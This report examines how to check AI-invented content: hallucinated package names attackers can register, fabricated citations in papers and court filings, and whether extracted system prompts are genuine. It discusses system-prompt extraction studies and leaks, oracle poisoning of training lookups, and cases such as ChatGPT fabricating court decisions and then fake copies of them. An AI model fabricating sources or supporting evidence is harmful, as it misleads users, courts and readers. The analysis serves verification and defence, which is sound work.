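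The study doesn't show that attackers have claimed half of all invented names. The 90 are mentions, not distinct names, and 36 of them are "pil", the import name of the image package Pillow. Another 18 are import names of other established packages, such as "faiss" and "skimage". So at least 54 of the 90 may come from the confusion that put 26 valid names on Churilov's list. Raj and Sahu also say they did not check whether each registered name was a poor imitation or a small but legitimate project, and over a third of their prompts were designed to provoke inventions. The study does show that a detector needs to do more than check whether a name exists.

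### Detectors and corrupted registries

Raj and Sahu's detector has two layers. The first flags any name that isn't on PyPI. The second examines existing packages using ten features of the name and the PyPI page. Two of those features, the number of listed maintainers and whether the page links to GitHub, provide 82% of the signal. A hand-written rule using only those two features did as well as the trained classifier, although the test sets contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated packages per model. An attacker could add a maintainer and a link, but Raj and Sahu did not test that.

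The experiment also shows why a second model may be a poor judge of the first. When the small Llama model kept producing flagged names, the system gave the task to the larger Llama model. That model also failed in 71 of 85 cases, often with the same names.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each package name a probability of being hallucinated. A name that isn't on PyPI starts at 98%. A package that exists but is less than 180 days old and lists no author starts at 30%. They treat this 30% as if it came from ten earlier cases, three of them hallucinations. If a reviewer finds the next such package legitimate, the figure falls to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. The 30% is their judgement rather than a measurement, and the estimate will stay close to it until reviewers have checked more packages.

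In Hillah and colleagues' test, all six models imported one recently registered package. The detector flagged it at 30%, but the researchers stress that it may well be legitimate. The models' agreement was worthless as evidence because they had copied the name from the prompt, which told them to use a library called that. On ordinary coding tasks, the same models invented almost no packages once the researchers had allowed for import names. How often models invent packages depends heavily on what users ask for.

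Software can also prevent invented names while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of 706,618 PyPI names. After the model writes "pip install", the program sets a token's probability to zero if no listed name begins with the letters so far plus that token. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. In tests on five small models, invention rates fell to zero from between 3.25% and 8.39%, and replies took 7% to 28% longer.

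The guarantee covers only install commands and depends on the quality of the list. It also makes a lookup useless for telling a remembered name from a guess, because a model that has learned of no suitable package must still output a listed name, which will pass the check.

A corrupted registry can do more damage if developers use it to train a model. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to name packages, look the names up in a saved copy of PyPI, and train the model to produce the names that exist and avoid the others. With a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters, this cut the rate of invented names from 21.23% to 2.56%. But if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup succeeds, the training makes the model more likely to recommend that name, and nothing in the process alerts the developer. The researchers call this oracle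 poisoning, where the oracle is the source used to check answers. They recommend auditing the saved copy for false registrations before training.

Churilov's rate of about 1% in six months suggests that such registrations are uncommon, but an attacker doesn't need many because a few names account for so many of the inventions. Names registered by attackers can also get into PackMonitor's list, which Liu and colleagues recommend updating regularly to include new packages. An older list leaves out the latest false registrations, but also the latest real packages. Churilov's earlier versions relied on such a list, so they counted some packages as invented even though the packages already existed when the models named them.

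## Invented citations

A citation can be partly invented, whereas a package name either appears in a registry or doesn't. A citation has authors, a title, a journal or conference, a year and usually an identifier, most often a DOI, which is a permanent code that leads to the work's page at its publisher. A model can get some of these parts right and invent the others, just as it can mix real and invented lines in a supposed system prompt. Even when every part is right, the work may not support the claim it is cited for.

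### Types of false citation

There are three main types:

- A wholly invented citation names a work that doesn't exist.
- A hybrid combines real parts that don't belong together, or real parts with invented ones. An example is a real title with the wrong authors.
- A misused citation names a real work that doesn't say what the citing text claims.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) confirmed 30 false references in papers on computing education. Thirteen were wholly invented. The other 17 were hybrids, with a real title and at least some false author names, and seven of these also named at least one author correctly.

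The first two types overlap, because models often build invented titles out of real ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper exists, but a real paper about grid computing has nearly the same title, and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

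Confirming that a cited source exists won't show whether it has been misused. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal rules. The lawyer who filed the brief admitted using an AI tool to revise it without checking its citations. He or she then filed a corrected version, which dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

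### Checking a citation step by step

One of Denny and colleagues' hybrids cites a 2023 conference paper called "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with a DOI and three authors. A reader could check it as follows:

1. Resolve the identifier. The DOI leads to a real paper with that title, so a reader who stopped here would accept the citation.
2. Match the title and authors in a bibliographic database. The title matches, but none of the three named researchers wrote the paper. The citation is a hybrid.
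3. Read the work and compare it with the citing sentence. The paper is about the opportunities and challenges of AI code generation in education. If the sentence said that students who used such tools got lower exam marks, the reader would have to find that result in the paper. A passage that only warned of the danger wouldn't be enough.

An identifier that leads to the wrong paper doesn't prove that the cited work is invented. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that one model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study but the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

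If a title search finds nothing, the reader can look for a complete list that should include the work. Its absence from that list is stronger evidence than a failed search, because search engines miss some real papers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check a citation to a paper called "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 conference, and found no such paper in the full conference proceedings.

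### Asking the model who wrote the work

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a model's own answers could expose its invented references. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They searched for each title in quotation marks on Bing and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing results for at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters.

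The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct question, they asked whether the work exists, using three wordings and collecting ten answers to each. The score was the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had the same model estimate how far each pair of author lists overlapped. The score was the average overlap.

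Hypothetical numbers show why the indirect question can work better. Suppose a model says "yes, it exists" 90% of the time for invented titles and 95% for real ones. It will say yes three times in a row for 73% of invented titles and 86% of real ones, so three yeses have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Now suppose the question is who wrote the work, and the model picks at random from five plausible names when the title is invented. Its three answers will agree 4% of the time (5 × 0.2³). If the model recalls the author of a real work 80% of the time, it will be right three times in a row 51% of the time. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 13.

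Agrawal and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random real title above a random invented one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The indirect question did better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but for GPT-4 it scored 0.878, about the same as the simplest direct question at 0.887. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model. Neither kind worked well on the smaller Llama models.

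The indirect test fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real work if the model has learned the title but not the authors.

Newer models still get authors wrong. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that authors were the least accurate part of a citation for every model tested. Topaz and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only 28.7% of the time. Models usually got the first author right and invented the rest. Someone using the indirect test today should therefore compare first authors, since comparing full lists would make many real papers look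 invented.

Direct questions may work less well on references from published papers. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references from their audit of conference papers, half of them valid and half invalid. The models judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. The best model scored 56%, mostly by calling nearly every reference invalid.

### How often models invent citations

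Topaz and colleagues ran the most recent large test of models without web search, in April and July 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. They searched for each title in four databases (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) and manually reviewed near matches. Of 24,518 replies, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find, and 14.9% were correct in every field. For the five models released in 2026, the figures were 35.3% and 31.8%, respectively.

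Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, 10.2% of the time, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with 54.6% of its replies correct in every field.

Fifty of the removed references were themselves fake but had appeared in print. The models' replies rarely resembled these fakes, which suggests that the models were inventing new references rather than repeating published ones.

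Models are more likely to invent citations to recent works than to older ones. Xu and colleagues checked 331,809 computer science citations from 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, and found that 50.3% were invalid. The rate rose from 27.6% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025, which models had little or no chance to see in training. The researchers rechecked 400 of the citations counted as invalid and confirmed that 392 were.

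Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems with search cited in answers to research questions. An address counted as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% depending on the system. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

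Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the test counts real pages as invented if they have gone offline and the archive never saved them. It also doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a tool that checks addresses, and could correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell below 1% for all three, from 16.0% for GPT-5.1. Other figures in the paper are less favourable, with likely inventions alone at 1.8% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

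### Audits of published papers

Invented references are much rarer in published papers than in models' raw answers, since authors find many references themselves and catch some of the false ones. GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, scanned most of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented references GPTZero found. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checks papers from three conferences on language processing for invented references.

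| Audit | Papers searched | Papers with invented references | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 in AI and security, 2020–2025 | 486 (0.86%) | At least two manual checks of each flagged reference |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 53 (1.1%) | GPTZero's experts checked each flagged reference |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 in language processing, 2024–2025 | 295 (1.7%) | Manual check of the original paper and web searches |
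| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 in computing education, 2021–2026 | 14 (0.27%) | Repeated manual searches, plus at least one provably false detail |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the audits cover different years and use different definitions. Denny and colleagues were the strictest and examined only some kinds of reference. But the increase over time is clear. In the language-processing conferences, the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (about 0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (about 2.6%). In 2026, ACL, one of those conferences, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after human experts confirmed that some of their references did not exist.

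In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger estimate of 146,932 invented citations for 2025 in four large collections of papers, projecting the last months of the year from the trend. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to databases by title. Some references had always failed to match because of ordinary errors, so they used the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to hallucination. This method can't show whether any particular citation is invented.

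Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that a separate audit in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 individual fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Some of the fabrications may be the work of people, including businesses that sell fake papers.

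### Counts of court filings

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists court decisions about material invented by AI. It includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

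These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The counts also depend on what a tracker includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

A model asked to support a citation it invented may invent the support too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the best-known cases, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

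### Errors of the checkers

Automatic checkers wrongly flag many real references. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as invented works, wrong authors or bad DOIs. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
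|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

If one reference in 100 has a problem, a flag from Hallucinator raises the probability that the flagged reference has one from 1% to only about 2.2%. A flag from HalRef barely changes that probability. The sample is small, so the ratios are rough, but they show why the conference audits needed people to confirm each case.

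Software that checks references against databases raises many false alarms because the databases are incomplete. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking them. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 136 were real works with wrong details.

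Titles also change. *citecheck* (2026) lists mismatches between preprints and their published versions among the common problems with reference lists. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a real 2020 paper, "AugMix", under the wrong title. The error may come from OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review, because its "cite" button gives the same wrong title. A checker that compares only titles could easily mistake this title for one that many models invented.

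Human-written references and database records contain errors too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, often because of special characters. In one record, the surname Chesñevar appeared as "Ches nevar". Another 225 references had real errors in the author list, most often a missing name.

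Some rules for sorting citation errors could misclassify invented references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) labels an unmatched reference a "broken link" if its DOI returns "not found", but an invented DOI does that too. It labels the reference a parsing error if the closest match scores at least 25%, so an invented title made from real ones could also be misclassified.

Checkers can also accept invented references. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 paper on hardware security that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. They couldn't find the paper, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it.

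### Applying these tests to hidden prompts

Asking about details also helps in judging a supposed system prompt. If a model gives the same exact date or unusual numerical limit in separate conversations, that is better evidence than repeated assurances that the prompt is real, because many other values were possible. Agreement on predictable details is much weaker evidence. A model inventing a prompt for a bank's chatbot might include a rule against giving investment advice every time, just as GPT-4 kept naming Hillier and Lieberman. Agreement also can't distinguish a real prompt from a decoy or a memorised older prompt, since the model can copy or recall the same details each time.

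The steps for looking up a citation don't work for system prompts, because there is no public index of them. Most operators don't publish their prompts, so a failed search is almost no evidence that a prompt is invented. A match in a collection of leaked prompts is also weak evidence that the prompt is real, unless someone has checked the leaked text against the original, because the collection may contain text that the model invented for another user.

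## Checking claimed instructions against an original or against behaviour

For a few products, users can compare a supposed system prompt with the original, because the operator has published it, included it in software that anyone can download, or confirmed a copy that somebody extracted. In experiments, researchers have the original because they wrote or chose it. Users of most commercial chatbots have no original, so they can only test whether the chatbot's behaviour matches the supposed prompt.

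### Prompts that operators publish

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed an EU code of practice that asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to regulators.

Anthropic has published dated prompts for Claude's website and phone apps since August 2024. But Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats without web search. All other chats, including every chat with web search, use a version that Anthropic doesn't publish. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, which programmers use to send requests to Claude from their own software. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system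 prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that they don't cover the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork either.

The published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt. That explanation is also a disclosure and needs separate evidence, but it is plausible, so a line missing from the published prompt may still be real.

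The comparison also has to use the right version of the prompt. One published prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the other newest models, while a later one lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Someone who compared an accurate copy of the first with the second might wrongly conclude that the model had made up the list. Even a perfect copy from the right day can differ slightly from the published text. For example, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder where the model's actual context has the date and time.

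xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, after two incidents in which somebody changed them without authorisation. The collection is now out of date. A September 2026 listing of the projects of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, gives 18 November 2025 as the last update to the prompts, though the company had changed other projects that month. The Future of Life Institute puts the last update in December 2025. On either date, the collection can't show whether a prompt from a later version of Grok is real.

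The collection had gaps even when xAI was updating it. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a prompt that told it to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. A user who had extracted the line earlier would have found no match in the official collection, even though it was real.

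A match can mislead too, because a model with web search can find a published prompt and present it as its own. Willison describes a screenshot in which Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4, appears to print its system prompt. He later added that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching. The text could then match that prompt word for word without being Heavy's own instructions. Turning web search off before comparing, if the product allows it, rules out this explanation.

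### Prompts that come with software

Coding agents that run on a user's computer often ship with their instructions. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes what looks like the entire GPT-5.5 prompt for OpenAI's open-source agent, Codex CLI, among the files on GitHub. One rule tells the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that this strange rule is real and explains why the company added it. Mistral also includes the prompts for its coding agent, Vibe, in the published source code, according to Willison. There may therefore be an original to check against for one product even if the company keeps its chatbot's prompt secret.

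Claude Code is not open source, but it too runs on the user's machine, and Willison intercepted the prompt it sends to the model. Such a recording shows what the program sent in that session. A file in the source code shows less, because the program may add other instructions as it works. For example, when a Codex user sets a goal for the agent, the program inserts further prompts at the end of a turn.

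Even a complete recording can miss text that the company's servers add afterwards. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's API that did not contain the date, and the model gave the correct date. The weights can't contain today's date, so OpenAI's servers must have added it to the context. If a line the model reports also appears in the software's files for the same version, that is therefore good evidence that the line is real, but a line's absence from the files is only weak evidence that the model invented it.

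### Company confirmations and experiments

A company may confirm that a document is real without confirming every sentence in a copy of it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text of about 14,000 tokens, the "soul document" that Anthropic had used in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document". She added that the extracted copies were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate, and that Anthropic was still revising the document.

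Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it has over 35,000 tokens, so it is more than twice as long as Weiss's copy. If a sentence in the copy is missing from the published document, the model may have invented it, or Anthropic may have removed it after Weiss extracted the copy. The published document therefore can't show which sentences in the copy were accurate at the time.

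Researchers avoid these problems by giving a model a prompt they already have, so they can measure how often a checking method gives the right answer. But their prompts may be much simpler than commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues left prompts over 256 tokens out of one of their three collections. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to as many as 3,500 tokens, judging by Willison's remark that the soul document is more than ten times as long. An error rate measured on short prompts may understate the rate on long ones.

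### Measuring how closely two texts match

To compare a copy with an original, Zhang and colleagues check whether the copy contains every sentence, or whether its coverage (the share of the original in the longest common subsequence) is at least 90%. Researchers also use two other measures:

- **ROUGE-L:** a score that also takes the length of the copy into account. In its usual form, it is 2 × the longest common subsequence ÷ (length of the original + length of the copy).
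- **Embedding similarity:** a program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Studies define "exact match" differently. Zhang and colleagues count a copy as an exact match if it contains every sentence of the prompt, even if it also contains other text. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, use the term only when the reply is identical to the prompt. Rates of exact matches from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

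Here is a made-up prompt for a library's chatbot:

> You are Nora, the assistant for Hill Library. Answer in at most two sentences. Never discuss overdue fines with visitors.

And here is a supposed copy:

> You are Nora, the assistant for Hill Library. Answer in at most three sentences. Never discuss fines with visitors.

If each word counts as one token, the original has 20 tokens and the copy has 19. The longest common subsequence contains every word of the original except "two" and "overdue", so its length is 18. Coverage is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%, which just passes, and ROUGE-L is 2 × 18 ÷ (20 + 19) = 92%. But only one of the three sentences matches exactly, and the copy has the wrong sentence limit and a broader ban on discussing fines.

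If the copy continues with 20 words of invented rules that don't lengthen the common subsequence, coverage stays at 90% because it ignores additions. ROUGE-L falls to 2 × 18 ÷ (20 + 39) = 61%. Coverage is therefore useful for checking whether the copy contains the original, but deciding whether to trust everything in the copy requires a measure that penalises additions.

A high score can even hide a reversed instruction. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. One altered version tells the agent to refuse to do all three. Another asks for future appointments and a short overview of the schedule, in different words and a different format. The reversed version scores higher on all four measures:

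| Measure | Reversed instruction | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared short phrases) | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR (matching words, with some credit for synonyms) | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The ROUGE-L score can be reproduced by counting words. If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words and the reversed version has 28. The reversed version replaces "should" with "must refuse to" and adds "refuse to" in two other places, but it keeps the other 21 words of the original in the same order. ROUGE-L is therefore 2 × 21 ÷ (22 + 28) = 84%. Coverage is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%, so the reversed instruction would also pass the 90% test.

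This single constructed example doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that no threshold on these measures can rule them out. BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, also gave the reversal a higher score. Das and colleagues apply embedding similarity to whole texts and count a score of 0.9 or more as a successful extraction. They chose that threshold because most scores in earlier research exceeded it, but they did not show that two texts scoring 0.9 contain the same instructions.

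Li and colleagues propose looking for matching keywords, including roles, subject terms and limits on behaviour. The limits are essential here because the reversed version keeps words like "calendar" and "meetings". A better way to check a disclosure is to go through the original rule by rule, mark each rule as the same, changed or missing, and list anything the copy adds. For the library prompt, this would show one correct statement and two changed rules, which is more useful than a score of 92%.

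### Comparing behaviour

A user who doesn't have the original prompt can give the supposed prompt to the model the service runs and see whether it behaves like the service. Li and colleagues express this as the similarity between replies produced with the real prompt and replies produced with the copy. The user needs to know which model the service runs and have access to it. Replies vary at random, so the user also needs several for each question. Zhang and colleagues, who use a similar comparison to guess which model a service runs, collect 20 replies from the service.

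Different prompts can produce similar replies. Almost any two prompts will lead to the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" An average over many questions can also hide a difference in one rule that affects only a few replies. A more informative test is to take an unusual rule from the supposed prompt, predict what the chatbot will do because of it, and check how often the same model does that without the rule.

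Suppose Hill Library keeps its prompt secret and a user has a supposed copy with two more rules. One tells the chatbot to be polite. The other tells it to recommend exactly four books, with the oldest last. The user asks for book recommendations in ten new conversations with the library's chatbot, without mentioning either rule. The user then puts the same questions to the same model with the supposed prompt, and again with an ordinary prompt for a library assistant. Here are some hypothetical results:

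| | Polite | Four books, oldest last |
|---|---|---|
| Library's chatbot | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Same model with the supposed prompt | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Same model with an ordinary prompt | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The politeness results are useless, because the model is polite with either prompt. The book results are strong evidence. If the supposed rule is real, the chatbot should follow it about 80% of the time. If the real prompt is more like the ordinary one, the pattern should appear about 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for seven hits and three misses is

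(0.8 ÷ 0.1)⁷ × (0.2 ÷ 0.9)³ ≈ 23,000

The three misses are evidence that the model wasn't given the rule, but they don't prove it, since the model also broke the rule twice when it definitely was given the rule. The user can multiply the probabilities of the results because separate conversations are independent once the model and prompt are fixed.

However, the ratio depends heavily on the 10%, which comes from only ten conversations. Suppose an ordinary prompt produces the pattern 30% of the time. The user would still have about a 15% chance of seeing it at most once in ten conversations, and the true likelihood ratio would be only about 22. A hundred conversations with the ordinary prompt would give a much more reliable estimate.

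The result also doesn't confirm the rest of the supposed prompt or the wording of the claimed instruction. A real prompt that said "recommend four books, newest first" would lead to the same lists.

### Tests of real rules

A user can test a prohibition only if the model would otherwise do the forbidden thing. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines of its prompt that mention goblins, so users can run the same tasks with and without the rule against mentioning them. This comparison works only because GPT-5.5 tends to mention goblins. If it seldom did, both sets of replies would contain almost no goblins, and users couldn't tell whether the rule had any effect.

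An odd example in a prompt can be easier to test. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude refused in almost the same words and drew a skateboarding axolotl. He didn't try the request without the prompt, but a model would be unlikely to choose a skateboarding axolotl by chance.

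Willison's check of a supposed GPT-5 prompt is weaker. Someone else had extracted a text that began with the current date and set the model's "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. When he asked GPT-5 about this setting, the model described it as concise, "about 3/10". But his question had included the unusual word, and a model that tries to be concise might choose 3 anyway. If it would choose 3 a quarter of the time without the setting, the likelihood ratio is at most 4. A useful control would be to ask about an invented setting with a similar name, since the first answer would be very weak evidence if the model also gave that setting a 3.

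The correct date is also weak evidence that the extracted text is accurate. It shows that OpenAI had added something to the context, but many hidden prompts contain the date. Willison suspected that the text was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before, but said he had not been able to confirm it.

A prompt can also contain a fact that the model couldn't have learned in training. In August 2026, Willison quoted a notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June under US export controls and access returned on 1 July, both after the model's training data ended. A user could ask Opus 5 in the app, with web search turned off, when Fable 5 had been unavailable, and then ask the same question through the API, where the published prompt doesn't apply, as a control. If only the app's model gave the right dates,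 it must have had them in its context. The question must not contain the dates, or the model could copy them.

### When training explains the behaviour

An invented prompt often describes the model's usual behaviour correctly. A model that is normally polite, brief and unwilling to help with crimes may invent a prompt that tells it to behave that way. The user can test all three rules and find that the chatbot follows them, but it would do so without a system prompt too. Confirming twenty such rules would be no better evidence than confirming three, since each result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

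An unusual habit can also come from training. ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy, which had its own system prompt. According to OpenAI, Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in other replies:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to training for the Nerdy personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt include instructions to use playful language but nothing about goblins, though a user who noticed the habit might guess that the prompt told the model to mention them.

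An invented Nerdy prompt with a goblin rule could therefore pass the same kind of test that the library's book rule passed. The model would mention goblins often with that prompt, as the real service did, and much less often with an ordinary prompt. A better control would ask for a nerdy, playful style without mentioning goblins. If the model still mentioned goblins often, the user would have no reason to believe the goblin rule was real.

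The control must also use the same version of the model. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found that during training the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. A user who measured the normal rate on an older version could mistake the effect of new training for a new instruction.

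## Agreement between repeated answers

Someone who has no original to compare with can still ask a chatbot the same thing many times. If it gives much the same system prompt in every conversation, people often conclude that the prompt is real. This is the consistency test, and the reasoning behind it has three steps:

1. If the text is in the context, the model copies it, so it comes out the same each time.
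2. If the model invents the text, it varies from one answer to the next.
3. Therefore, text that comes out the same each time is real.

The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that invented text varies. If it always did, stable text couldn't be invented. The premise that copying is reliable matters for the opposite case, since it would mean that text that keeps changing isn't a copy. Even if both premises were true, they wouldn't prove the conclusion, because decoys and memorised text can be stable too.

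### A classifier trained on agreement

Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method whose accuracy they could measure. They set up services on 11 models, each with a prompt they had chosen, and sent each service about 100 differently worded requests (15 for GPT-4, to save money). They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to estimate how much of the real prompt each answer contained, given the other answers from the same service.

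The training set had 16,000 examples made from 400 prompts. Each example joined the answers for one prompt in random order, and the classifier had to predict what share of the prompt's tokens appeared in the first answer. To score a new answer, the researchers averaged the predictions over eight random orders. They took the answer with the highest score as their guess and called it confident if the score was above 90%.

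They tested the method on 853 other prompts in three collections. For five of the six models in their main chart, more than 90% of the confident guesses were correct in every collection. The exception was Alpaca-7B, a small early model, at 80%.

The same experiments show that models often change real text slightly when they copy it. The guesses for GPT-4 covered at least 90% of the prompt in 86.0% of cases, but contained every sentence exactly in only 63.3%. For one Vicuna model, the figures were 94.2% and 42.5%. Some differences are only in capitals or spacing, but others change the meaning. In one prompt, the model was supposed to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. A copy with only "greater than 0.5" still covered 90.9% of the prompt. So small differences between answers are weak evidence that a prompt is invented.

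Randomness had less effect on copying. Raising the temperature to 1 changed the largest Llama 2 model's success rate by less than one percentage point and lowered the rates of two other models by at most 12 points.

The classifier's precision doesn't show how well it would detect a prompt invented by a model that had none, because every service in the test had a real prompt. The wrong guesses were failed attempts to copy that prompt, and some were easy to recognise. In one case, GPT-4 replied that the user hadn't provided the text it was supposed to analyse.

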